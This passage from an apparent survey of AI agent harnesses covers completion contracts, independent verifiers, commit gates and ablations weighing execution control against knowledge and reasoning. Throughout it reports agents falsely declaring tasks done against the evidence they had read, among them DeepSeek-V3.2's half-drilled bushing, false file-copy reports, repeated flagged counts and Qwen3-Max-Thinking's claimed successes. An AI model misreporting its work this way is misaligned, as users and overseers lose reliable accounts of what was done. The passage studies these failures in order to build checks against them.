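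A read can be stale, so the agent should treat a missing refund as unknown, not false, until the service's maximum delay has passed. Reads can also be incomplete. When tools returned partial data, Kaynar and colleagues' monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A version that relied entirely on code did not lower it at all, because answers such as the $32,000 revenue total matched the rows the agent had received.

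Agents do check the wrong field in practice. In four of 21 false completion reports in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), the agent had mistaken a folder's total for the file it was supposed to check. In six others, the agent read an empty target and reported completion anyway. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a similar case, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a bushing, a short metal sleeve, with a hole through its full 30 mm. The measurements showed that the hole stopped after 15 mm. In its last message, the agent wrote that the hole was only half the required length, then declared the part done.

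## Completion checks that the agent does not control

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the right measurements of its bushing and still declared the part done, because the harness left that decision to the agent. An independent completion check is code outside the agent that reads the state and decides whether to accept the agent's claim that it has finished. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes such a check but does not compare runs with and without it. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Michał Orzechowski, Renata Słota and Jacek Kitowski add a deadline and recovery rules, and test the result on a live data service.

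### The completion contract

Before the agent receives a task, an operator (a person or a program) fills in a contract from a template, without the agent's involvement. The contract has five parts: a state condition that code can test, a start time, a deadline, the party responsible (in this study always the agent) and a recovery policy.

The verifier is an ordinary program that runs outside the agent's session. It can read the same kind of state as the agent's tools but cannot change anything, and its readings never enter the agent's context. It reads the state at fixed intervals until the deadline and returns one of three verdicts:

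- **Fulfilled:** a reading at or before the deadline met the condition.
- **Violated:** the verifier could read the state, but no reading met the condition in time.
- **NotDetermined:** the verifier could not read enough of the state to decide.

A gate blocks the agent's completion claim until the verdict is Fulfilled. If the state becomes correct only after the deadline, the first verdict stays Violated, but the task can still finish through recovery.

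After a Violated verdict, the verifier looks for the cause by checking whether the agent sent a valid operation for the right target in time and how the service behaved afterwards.

| Evidence | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The agent sent no valid operation for the right target | call the agent again and give it the exact target |
| The agent acted correctly and in time, but the change came late | wait and read again |
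| Both went wrong | call the agent again, then wait |
| The evidence does not settle the cause | escalate and read the state again |

Recovery stops after three rounds or 120 seconds. If the condition still does not hold, the task ends as "unverified".

### Copying one file

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a 4,096-byte file to site B and confirm that it arrived. The contract requires site B to hold 4,096 bytes of the file within 30 seconds. Some models made the mistake in this timeline during the experiment, but the times are invented.

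| Time | Agent and service | Verifier and gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent receives the task | The verifier starts reading site B every 3 seconds and finds 0 bytes |
| 8 s | The agent requests a transfer to "Site B", the site's display name. The service needs an internal identifier but accepts the call | 0 bytes |
| 12 s | The agent reports that the file has arrived | The gate holds the report back |
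| 30 s | Health monitoring shows no problem | 0 bytes; verdict Violated, cause: agent |
| 31 s | The agent tries again with the internal identifier | A new 30-second window starts |
| 52 s | The file arrives | 4,096 bytes; verdict Fulfilled; the gate releases the report |

If the agent had used the right identifier and the network had been slow, the verifier would have waited instead of calling the agent again.

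### Five ways to accept a claim

The experiment used Onedata, a system that joins storage sites run by different operators and passes changes between them with some delay. The two tasks were to copy a file to a named site and to delete a file from every site. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2 and Llama 3.3, each attempted both tasks eight times, for 56 runs per condition. In another 56 runs of the copying task, the researchers delayed transfers by 35 seconds, so no copy could meet the 30-second deadline, although the calls still succeeded.

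The gate was off in these runs. Orzechowski and colleagues recorded them and then worked out which claims each of five policies would have accepted:

- Self-report accepts the agent's word.
- Call and health monitoring accepts unless a call fails or the service raises an alarm.
- A transcript judge, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the agent's calls and final answer but not the state.
- A single state read looks at the service once, when the agent reports.
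- Observation until the deadline is the contract's own method.

| Policy | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Good copies not accepted (of 33) | Delayed copies accepted (of 56) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Call and health monitoring | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Transcript judge | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Single state read | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Observation until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

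The zeros in the bottom row are true by definition, because that policy supplied the verdicts against which the researchers scored the others.

Self-reports were wrong in both directions. Some agents falsely reported completion, while nine whose copy had arrived never reported it. Monitoring did worst when transfers were slow, because there was no technical fault to detect. The transcript judge rarely accepted failed runs, but it also accepted few successful ones and none of the 40 correct deletions. Like the judges in Advani's study, it did not see the records.

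On copies, checking the state once worked almost as well as observing it until the deadline. On deletions, the single check accepted nine of the 16 failures. If a check had found the whole condition met before the deadline, the verdict would normally have been Fulfilled. The nine checks therefore probably came too late or tested only part of the contract, which required that the file's path be gone and that no site keep any of its bytes.

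The verdicts also depend on the deadline. In 19 of the 23 failed copies, the file never arrived because the agent had requested no transfer or named the wrong target. The other four files arrived after the 30-second deadline. With a 25-second deadline, 13 copies would have been late, and with a 40-second deadline, only one.

### What agents had read before false reports

In 20 of the 21 false reports of a finished copy, the agent had made at least one read-back check before claiming success.

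| What went wrong | Reports | What the agent had read |
|---|---|---|
| It ignored the reading | 6 | nothing at the target site |
| It read the job's status instead of the data | 5 | that the service had accepted the transfer job, while the target held zero bytes |
| The copy was late | 5 | a real copy, which arrived after the deadline |
| It read the wrong signal | 4 | a total for the parent folder, which it took for the file |
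| It never read | 1 | nothing |

The table has five late copies but the deadline analysis has four, so they must classify at least one run differently. A user who did not care about the 30-second deadline would count the late copies as successes, which would leave 16 false reports.

Requiring agents to read the state before claiming success could have helped in only one of these 21 runs. In the other 20, the agent needed to choose better what to read, or to make a decision that followed from what it read.

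Better instructions prevented many of the failures. In a separate comparison, Orzechowski and colleagues gave agents the exact target, the condition and the deadline, and told them to keep checking until the copy arrived or time ran out. Failed copies fell from 23 to 8 of 56, and transfers to the wrong target fell from 10 to none. But the agents still reported six of the eight failed copies as complete.

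### Results with the gate on

With the gate on, all 56 ordinary copying runs ended with a verified copy. The first attempt had failed in 29 of them. The agent had to act again in 16 of those, and in the other 13 the escalation step only had to reread the state. With delayed transfers, 53 of 56 runs ended with a verified copy, all after the original deadline, and the other three ended as unverified. All 50 deletion runs ended with a verified deletion.

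None of the 109 accepted copies failed the same check in later readings, which puts the true rate of such failures below about 3.4% with 95% confidence. But the check covered only file size, so a corrupted file with the right number of bytes would have passed every time.

Choosing the recovery method based on the cause helped. A harness that always waited would have completed at most 40 of the 56 ordinary runs, because waiting does not help if the transfer was never requested. A harness that always called the agent again would have made unnecessary calls in 13 ordinary runs and 39 delayed runs.

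The verifier could not always find the cause. In 18 of the 55 runs with an injected delay, the agent never sent a valid transfer, so there was no sign of the slow network. In the other 37, the verifier identified the delay. For the 39 failures without an injected delay, its diagnosis matched a blind review by the researchers in 28 cases. A wrong diagnosis can waste time, but it cannot get a false claim accepted, because the gate still requires a Fulfilled verdict.

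The gate raised model charges by 5% to 17% for the two models with billing data. The cost of an ordinary copying run with Claude Sonnet 5 rose from about 20 to 23 cents. The verifier needs no language model, and monitoring 100 open contracts used about a third of one processor core.

### Withholding a suspect value

Many tasks end in an answer instead of a change, and the agent may base that answer on a faulty lookup. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied services that ignore part of a request but report success. They tested 15 public research services and found such failures in 11. One service ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count 691 times too large.

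Their harness, SilentGuard, tests a count by sending extra queries whose results must add up. If *N* is the number of records the service reports, then

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

Suppose 90 samples in a catalogue passed quality control, and 30 of those are tumours. The harness queries the number of tumours, the number of non-tumours and the total, then tests whether the first two add up to the third. If the service ignores the tumour filter, all three queries return 90, and the test fails because 90 + 90 does not equal 90. The harness can therefore detect the fault without knowing the right answer. It repeats the call once, and if the test fails again, it removes the number from the reply. It also rejects any final answer with a count that has not passed the test.

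The main experiment asked seven open-weight models to count records in a simulated catalogue with such faults.

| What the harness did | Wrong answers, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warned, and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withheld the value | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

When agents received an earlier version of the warning, they repeated the flagged number in 64.4% of runs. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on tasks without faults to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so the agents had not simply missed it. The six agents that reported success after finding no file at site B had also received evidence that contradicted their reports.

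Withholding makes the agent abstain but does not recover the answer. Correct answers on faulty lookups fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and the agent gave no count in 95.8% of those runs. On tasks without a fault, accuracy stayed at 84.9%. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of all tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong.

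A warning alone works much better with some newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of faulty runs without a guard, 11.3% with a warning and 0% with withholding. However, the warning set-up lowered Sol's accuracy on tasks without faults from 98.6% to 77.8%. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna still gave wrong counts in more than half of their faulty runs after a warning.

Agents recovered far more often when the harness stopped a bad request before it ran. Dip and colleagues tested agents on nine real services, using documentation with one wrong filter name. Adding SilentGuard to the harness cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from checking each request against the service's published list of parameters. When a request failed this check, the agent got an error with a list that often included the right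 name.

The test misses faults that leave the sums consistent. On six kinds of fault written after the design was final, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. A version that repaired counts automatically did worse on these faults, returning 49 wrong counts marked as verified.

### Comparing changes before the database saves them

A completion gate acts after the agent has made its changes. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) points out that a rejection can therefore leave refunds or cancellations in place. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built EffectMatch, a system that makes the comparison before the database saves anything.

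In their example, an agent has to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". Beforehand, the application fixes the approved outcome *A*, a list of every change that the operation may make. The agent's command then runs inside a transaction, which lets the database cancel a group of changes together. EffectMatch collects the actual changes *E*, including any that the database makes automatically in response to the command, and compares the two:

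- If *E* is complete and equals *A*, the database saves the changes.
- If *E* is complete and differs from *A*, the database cancels them all.
- If EffectMatch cannot establish that *E* is complete, the database does not save them either.

In the example, an automatic rule in the database also adds a notification. The command returns success, and a read-back of the invoice would show "paid". But *E* contains one more change than *A*, so the database cancels both changes. For Mara, the only refund in *A* would be €54 on the Corvo. If the shop kept refunds in its own database, a refund on the Aster would never be saved.

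EffectMatch saves an agent's changes only if they match an approved outcome. The researchers wrote these outcomes for 12 business tasks, using the request, the initial records and the business rules. In one task, a customer cancels the unshipped part of an order, and the correct refund is 35. When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result. Across the 12 tasks, it saved all 36 correct runs, rejected all 117 runs with a wrong state, and accepted 27 runs in which a call ran twice but left the right state. Software that cancelled changes only after a tool error saved all 117 wrong results and rejected 12 of the 27 runs with a harmless repeated call.

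EffectMatch did equally well on a larger set of 206 tasks, but the approved outcomes there came from saved runs that were already correct. The test therefore measured how well it compares outcomes, not the harder job of writing the approvals. In 108 runs with live agents, every agent produced the right changes, so those runs could show only whether the check interferes with correct work. It interfered in three runs before the researchers fixed how a run ends.

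On 18 simulated business tasks, the check typically added about a millisecond. A separate check that the database's configuration allowed no unmonitored changes added about 15 milliseconds to another test. Outside services are a greater obstacle, because many cannot hold a payment or an email for inspection. For these services, Zhang and colleagues' method can restrict the request beforehand and stop later steps if the result is wrong, but it cannot undo a completed action.

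### Deciding which actions to check

Checks cost more when they need a language model or a person, so a harness may have to choose which actions to check. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a rule for each tool call. The options include running the call directly, verifying it first, trying it in a sandbox and asking a person to approve it. For each option, let *p* be the chance that the call is wrong, *c* the harm if it is (from 0 to 1) and *γ* the share of the risk that remains after the check. Let *k* be the computing cost and *q* the cost of involving a person, with weights *λ* and *μ*. The harness picks the option with the lowest

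*J* = *γpc* + *λk* + *μq*

Suppose a check removes 58% of the risk (*γ* = 0.42), has a computing cost *λk* of 0.02, and requires no human involvement. The check is worthwhile when 0.58*pc* exceeds 0.02, which means *pc* must exceed about 0.034. If a refund and a search each have a 10% chance of being wrong, with harms of 0.5 and 0.1, then *pc* is 0.05 for the refund and 0.01 for the search, so the harness should check only the refund.

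All the evidence for this rule comes from a simulation that uses assumed values for how well each check works. The table compares rules that use the same amount of compute.

| Rule | Runs with a seriously harmful error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Check the actions most likely to be wrong | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Check those with the highest *p* × *c* | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
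| CASEL with verification as the only check | 15.53% | 0% |
| CASEL with a risk budget for each run | 11.82% | 4.3% |

Taking harm into account cut serious errors by more than half, but a simple ranking by *p* × *c* reduced them about as much as the full rule. CASEL's main advantage was that it interrupted people less often. The risk budget made things worse because once a run had exhausted it, the harness used its checks on low-risk actions late in the run.

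When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed effectiveness of every check, CASEL's rate of serious errors rose from 7.02% to 21.0%. The effectiveness of real checks varies at least this much, as the terminal agents and Leni's spreadsheet check showed, so a company would have to measure how well its own checks work before relying on the rule. If a verifier takes as little to run as the one on Onedata, it would be simpler to check every task.

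### Writing the right condition

An independent check works only if its condition is correct. *VReAct* (2026) explains that a gate made of fixed code passes any wrong result that meets its condition. For example, a contract that required "a refund on order 5108" would have accepted Mara's refund on the wrong lamp.

For common requests, a shop could write a better condition as a template, such as "the item with the lowest height in the catalogue has a refund, and no other item does". Requests in a customer's own words are harder to turn into conditions. In a pilot by Orzechowski and colleagues, a fixed prompt produced the right contract for all 112 goals, but every goal came from one of the study's two templates.

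A checker that has to work out what counts as completion may repeat the agent's mistake. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used a separate model session to check an agent's work on 108 long desktop tasks. The checker received the request and the saved files but none of the agent's messages. It reliably detected some missing work, such as a calendar with only 8 of 14 events. But when the agent had misread a source, the checker tended to misread it the same way. It passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Even so, the agent fully completed 26.9% of tasks with the checker and 23.1% without it.

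A model can also write the condition as code before the agent starts. In *Veritas*, a model wrote checks without seeing a correct solution or any attempt at the task. Cohen's kappa measures how well their verdicts agreed with the official ones, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A check that delivered no verdict counted as wrong. On τ²-bench, the Veritas harness reached 0.79, while seven ordinary harnesses with the same model ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. Without its library of domain rules, such as baggage allowances, Veritas fell to 0.47. Veritas also had the benchmark author's note on what each task tests, which a real customer would not supply.

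The generated checks mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A completion gate that used such a check would often make an agent change work that was already right.

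## How much execution control, knowledge and reasoning each contribute

Execution controls such as idempotency keys, read-back checks and completion gates prevented wrong outcomes in many experiments without any change to the model. Some researchers conclude that agents now lack execution control more than anything else. Others think that missing facts or weak models matter more, and experiments support each view.

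### What agents lack most

Leading models already write valid calls, which is the starting point of the case for control. On Thinkingbox, nearly all the failures of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 involved a tool problem that the model did not resolve, and ordinary code can detect many such problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and argues that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) report finding 28 defects in the graders of their own software repair benchmark. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

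Wang and colleagues go further and argue that a stronger model, a longer prompt or more retries cannot fix a long workflow, because its success rate is still the product of its steps' reliabilities and the facts it needs are still missing. But a stronger model would change those reliabilities. If each step's reliability rose from 95% to 99%, a ten-step workflow would succeed about 90% of the time instead of 60%.

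Those who think knowledge matters most point out that a valid tool call based on a wrong belief is still wrong, and that a gate that reads an outdated record will approve it. Those who think the model's capability matters most reply that a capable model looks up missing facts and recovers from errors, so it needs less execution control and less supplied knowledge.

Checking whether calls are valid cannot show how much execution control, knowledge and reasoning each contribute. Mara's refund went wrong even though the call was valid, and a confirmation step, a record of the lamps' heights or a more careful model could each have prevented the error.

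### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison changes one thing at a time and uses the same tasks, starting records and grader. Comparing harnesses also requires using the same model at the same thinking setting, and comparing models requires using the same harness, tools and instructions.

The agents being compared also have to match in compute. Execution control adds reads, waits and retries, so an agent with more control usually uses more tokens. Its advantage may come from those extra tokens unless the comparison includes a version that can use as many tokens in another way.

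The effect of one part can also depend on whether the other is present. Let *y*₀ be the score with neither part, *y*_C the score with control, *y*_K the score with knowledge, and *y*_CK the score with both. Control is then worth *y*_C − *y*₀ to an agent without the knowledge and *y*_CK − *y*_K to an agent with it. A fair way to divide the credit is to average the two:

control's share = ½[(*y*_C − *y*₀) + (*y*_CK − *y*_K)]

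Knowledge's share is calculated the same way, and the two shares add up to the total gain, *y*_CK − *y*₀. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value. Calculating it requires all four scores, which few studies of agents measure.

### ZTE's four-way test

Wang and colleagues did measure all four. Their telecommunications workflow turns a customer's requirements into design documents. In the company's main evaluation, the share of jobs completed without human help rose from 50% to 100%, but control, knowledge and evaluation all changed at once. The researchers therefore ran an ablation, which adds or removes one part at a time. Every version used the same model on 120 cases, with 13 runs each.

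The control part had a gate after each activity, a state machine, and records kept outside the conversation. The knowledge part translated users' business terms into the developers' terms and searched past projects and documents. Another version had neither part but got a longer prompt and more retries, and it used as much compute as the version with both.

| Version | Completed | F1 | Minutes per job |
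|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with a long prompt | 50% | 0.267 | 440 |
| Control added | 75% | 0.334 | 250 |
| Knowledge added | 60% | 0.519 | 400 |
| Both added | 90% | 0.569 | 170 |
| Longer prompt and more retries | 60% | 0.336 | 415 |

F1 measures how closely the content of an agent's document matches the reference answer. It combines recall *R*, the share of the reference answer that the document contains, with precision *P*, the share of the document that matches the reference, as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A document scores well only if it contains most of the reference answer and little else.

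By the formula above, control accounts for 27.5 of the 40 points gained in completion and knowledge for 12.5. Knowledge contributed more to the gain in F1, 0.24 compared with 0.06 from control. The extra compute alone raised completion by only 10 points, so it cannot explain most of the gain. The experiment did not test the claim about stronger models, because it used the same model throughout.

Completion is a weaker standard than a correct final state. The gates' basic contract covers the location, number and line count of files, so a document with the wrong content can meet it. Even with both parts, the documents had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.42, so more than half of what they contained did not match the reference. By ZTE's own figures, knowledge contributes about four times as much as control to correct content.

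Wang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, removing parts from the full system. Removing the gates lowered completion from 88.3% to 65.8%. Removing knowledge retrieval lowered it only to 84.2%, but F1 fell from 0.569 to 0.371. The effects were in the same direction as in the first experiment but differed in size. Adding knowledge to a system with control had raised completion by 15 points, whereas removing retrieval lowered it by about 4.

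The reverse experiment is weaker confirmation than it appears. The two experiments used different sets of cases, yet their baselines have identical figures for completion, recall, precision and time, and the versions with longer prompts and more retries have identical figures for recall, precision and time. Separate measurements would rarely match so closely. ZTE was also testing its own product, and experts judged documents that its agents wrote, so there was no final database to check against a correct one.

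### Rules that the tools do not reveal

The benchmark World of Workflows, which does grade databases, simulates a company's IT and administration systems. Its agents face a different problem, because changing one record can silently change others. In one example, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee named Alice, and the system also changes the equipment's priority without mentioning it in its reply. The agent then makes a transfer that breaches policy only because of the new priority.

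Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, built a harness called E-Ledger. It turns the written policy into code that approves or blocks every proposed action, and keeps a running record of what the agent has learned about the state. It also has an initially empty store for hidden rules.

The harness fills the store by experiment. After a run, a model looks for changes that the tool replies don't explain and proposes a rule. Another agent then tests the rule in a fresh copy of the system. In one case, the model first guessed that the system raised the cost of equipment priced above $10,000. Tests with cheaper equipment showed that the system changed its cost too, that this happened when the item was created, and that a later correction stayed in place. When the researchers compared the 54 rules stored across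 four models with the system's real rules, 49 were fully correct, five were partly correct and none were wrong.

The main measure is the safe task completion rate (STCR), the average over tasks of

*J* = *C* × *P*₀ × *P*₁ × … × *P*ₗ

*C* is 1 if the agent reached the requested goal or correctly recognised that it could not do so safely. Each *P*ₜ is 1 if the action at step *t* complied with policy, given the true state at that moment, and 0 otherwise. One forbidden action therefore makes the score 0, however the run ends.

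| Model | Basic loop | Harness without learned rules | Harness with learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20% | 25% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 50% | 80% |

Execution control without the learned rules substantially helped only DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On average, the share of runs without a policy violation rose from 66% to 91%, but the share of tasks completed, safely or not, fell from 50% to 43%. For most of the models, the harness mainly replaced unsafe runs with unfinished ones. The approval code could block a forbidden action, but it could not provide an alternative, and it had no information about changes that the tools had not reported.

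The learning process also revised the instructions and the approval code, so the last column does not measure the effect of the rules alone. To isolate that effect, Gao and colleagues removed parts of the finished harness and tested it with GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Removed from the finished harness | STCR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Learned hidden rules | 40% |
| Tracking of the current state | 65% |
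| Approval code | 70% |

The learned rules account for 35 of the 45 points between the initial harness and the finished one. The test set has only 20 tasks, so each task is worth five points. The agent completed seven fewer tasks without the rules, two fewer without state tracking and one fewer without approval. The two smaller drops could be chance. Each test task is also the same type as some of the tasks used for learning, so the rules fitted the test unusually well.

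In a separate test, models received the rules without any of the harness's control. They read 50 sequences of actions and had to name exactly those that broke the policy. Every model scored 0.10 to 0.22 higher with the rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models could use the knowledge without a harness to enforce it.

Test runs with the full system cost about two to five times as much as runs with the basic loop, and no version was tested with the same budget for plain retries. Learning required a copy of the company's system in which agents could experiment safely. Skipping the experiments and storing the model's guesses directly left the completion rate at 80% but lowered the share of runs without a violation from 95% to 85%.

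### Facts about the tools themselves

An agent can also lack knowledge of whether a tool is working. The harness often has this information because it receives every timeout and error, but it may not pass it to the agent. *Agent Harness Awareness* (Agrawal and Nagpal, 2026) tested the effect of passing it on.

Three models had to fetch a customer record through one of two equivalent tools or wait. One group received only the tool descriptions, another received a status report with the same neutral values for both tools, and the third received a report with real figures for recent successes, delays and errors. Each group made 72 decisions.

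| What the model saw | Records fetched |
|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | 65.3% |
| Neutral status report | 69.4% |
| Real status report | 95.8% |

The neutral report rules out the report's format as the cause. With real figures, the models picked the best tool in all 69 cases where they picked one. In the other three, they waited because both tools were in poor condition, and the study counted waiting as failure.

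In a smaller replication with live network connections, models picked the tool named `tool_alpha`, which the task description mentioned first, in 17 of 18 decisions made without real figures. More thinking could hardly have helped, since nothing in the context distinguished the tools.

Knowledge had a large effect here, but only on a single read call, where a wrong choice did not change any records. Ordinary software could have used the same figures to redirect the call, and Agrawal and Nagpal recommend leaving routine switching to such software. They think the information is more useful when the alternatives differ in ways that matter to the task, such as price or how recent the data is, but they did not test this.

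### The same model in different harnesses

Huawei's openJiuwen project tested a harness on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks that grades the final state of the machine. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen Team, 2026) reports a score of 93.5% with Claude Opus 5. The same model scored 83.4% in Anthropic's own agent, and Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, scored 86.0% in that agent. In this comparison, changing the harness raised the score about four times as much as changing the model.

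The two harnesses may not have had the same limits. Both allowed 100 steps, but Huawei's team counted only actions such as clicks and typing, and its agent could run any number of shell commands. Huawei's harness also gives the model about two dozen working rules, most of them written in response to observed failures. If those failures occurred on the benchmark's own tasks, the rules would help less on other tasks.

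The harness combines knowledge and control. Before the agent acts, a read-only pass loads guidance on the relevant applications and inspects the files named in the task. According to the team, this is done in advance because agents don't look up guidance when they don't know what they are missing. Mara's agent likewise could have opened the catalogue at any time, but didn't know it needed to.

| Removed | Tasks tested | Score with it | Score without it |
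|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and inspection before acting | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| Progress reminders and refusal of repeated failures | 93 | 83.2 | 77.1 or 78.1 |
| Checks after each action | 49 | 49 | 47 |

Without the first part, the agent lost three tasks, two of them because it did not know a convention, for example that "the current directory" meant the open terminal's directory. The points lost in the last row did not result from a missing check.

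These losses are imprecise. Each version ran only once, and in the top and bottom rows the full agent had a perfect score, so any other run could only match it or do worse. A second run of the full agent might also have lost a task or two. In the middle row, the team also changed the number of screenshots in the context from three to either one or all of them. That row mixes categories too, because the reminders supply knowledge while the refusals are a form of execution control.

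On other tasks, the harness matters less. In *RIFT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build a working 3D scene from a single photograph of a room, with doors and drawers that open. A program scored each saved scene from 0 to 100. On 30 of the scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.7 in its own harness, Codex, 43.8 in Claude Code and 42.5 in a minimal harness with one command-line tool. Two weaker models also varied by only four or five points across harnesses. Scores varied more between models within Claude Code, from 18.0 for GLM 5.3 Flash to 56.1 for Claude Opus 5.5.

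Wu and colleagues attribute the best model's lead to its spatial perception and its ability to correct errors. The test shows that a strong model can organise much of the feedback by itself when it has a command line. Feedback may still be important, because even the minimal harness let agents run simulations and inspect the results.

### Better models in the same harness

Thinkingbox tests different models in the same harness, with the same instructions, tools and simulated user. Most models ran at a medium thinking setting. Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32.09% of attempts and its successor, Claude Opus 5, completed 66.50%.

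The success rate rose much more in car insurance, from 8% to 66%, than in retail, from 69% to 81%. The insurer's rules run to 2,471 words, compared with 945 for the retailer's, but both models had them and could search them. Opus 5 therefore did better without more facts or control from the harness. It made better use of what it had, or its training had already taught it how to do such work.

Comparing two models cannot separate those explanations, because new weights can improve both knowledge and reasoning. The 34-point gap may also overstate the progress. The gain over Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 59.19% in the same harness, is about seven points. Some feature of the harness may have lowered Opus 4.6's score, such as the limit of 4,096 tokens per response or the marker that agents must write to end a conversation.

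Liu and colleagues also found large gaps between models when the harness and number of turns were fixed. They gave eight models 13 tasks, each to build a piece of engineering or business software from a specification. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 passed all 13, GPT-5.6 Sol passed nine and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed two. One of the 13 graders was too weak to provide much evidence, but that cannot explain gaps this large.

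### Training on final states

Li and colleagues also improved Qwen3.8-27B directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was 1 if the state grader marked the final state correct and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for valid calls or polite messages.

The model attempts each training task eight times. The method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt's reward *r*ᵢ with the average *r̄* of its group, scaled by the group's standard deviation *σ*:

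*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an *A* of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts have the same result, there is nothing to compare, so the researchers replaced such groups with others. They chose 187 training tasks that the model seemed able to solve sometimes but not always.

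After 50 rounds of training, the model's success rate on the benchmark rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, higher than that of GPT-6 Astra or Kimi-K3. The largest gain was 14.5 points in the bank's IT support, and the smallest was 3.9 points in retail. None of the benchmark's tasks appeared in training, but the model may have learned general facts about the kinds of companies in the benchmark, so the gain may not come from better reasoning alone.

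Kundu and Milletari point out that the number of tasks the model solved in all 20 attempts nearly tripled. Much of the improvement therefore seems to be the model doing reliably what it could already do sometimes. The hotel booking that needed a manager's approval fits this reading, since the rule was the same before and after training. A harness that blocked the change without a recorded approval would have had the same effect on that booking, though somebody would have had to code that check.

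Training did not make up for a weak starting point. With a lighter form of training, the completion rate of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 5.65% to 13.33%, but most of the gain came from retail, where the rate rose from 20% to 42%. In car insurance, the model completed only 4.7% of attempts after training.

### More thinking by the same model

Changing only a model's thinking time, meaning how much it writes to itself before it acts, is the cleanest test of reasoning because the harness and the knowledge in the model's weights stay the same. Wu and colleagues ran this test on 30 of their scenes.

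| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.2 | 36.4 | 39.7 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 24.9 | – |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 12.4 | – | 20.2 | – | 13.0 | – |

GPT-6 Astra gained 12.5 points between the medium and ultra reasoning settings, about three times its gain from the best change of harness. About three-quarters of the 12.5 points came between high and ultra. At high, the model trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 16.4 points, and ultra closed more than half of that gap. Thinkingbox tested GPT-6 Astra at medium, so its score of 58.31% there may understate what the model can do.

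Raising the reasoning setting hardly changed how DeepSeek's model performed, and GLM did worse at maximum than at high. Agents had four hours of working time per scene, and GLM's long reasoning in each turn left it fewer turns to inspect and correct its work. In tests by Liu and colleagues with a three-hour limit, GLM spent up to half an hour on a single turn, and four of its 13 runs hit the limit.

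In a separate trial, Liu and colleagues doubled GLM's turn limit from 100 to 200. Its circuit simulator, which had solved none of ten test circuits, then passed. But its logic synthesiser, a program that turns hardware descriptions into circuits, still produced no legal result.

Reasoning also seems to help strong models with everyday requests such as issuing refunds, though these differ greatly from building a scene. Nearly all the models in ShellBench did better with more thinking, and Kaynar and colleagues' agents fabricated more answers without step-by-step reasoning.

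Some of the benefit of the extra time may come from facts that the agents used it to look up. Models that reason at length can also still report their results falsely, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking did when it claimed many successes it had not achieved. If a lost reply leaves two possible histories that look the same to the agent, it can't work out which one happened by reasoning alone.

### Why the ranking depends on the bottleneck

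The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their agents failed for different reasons. For a rough model, let *k* be the chance that the agent has the facts it needs when it acts. Let *r* be the chance that it then decides on the right actions, and *c* the chance that those actions take effect and that any slip gets repaired. Then

P(correct final state) = *k* × *r* × *c*

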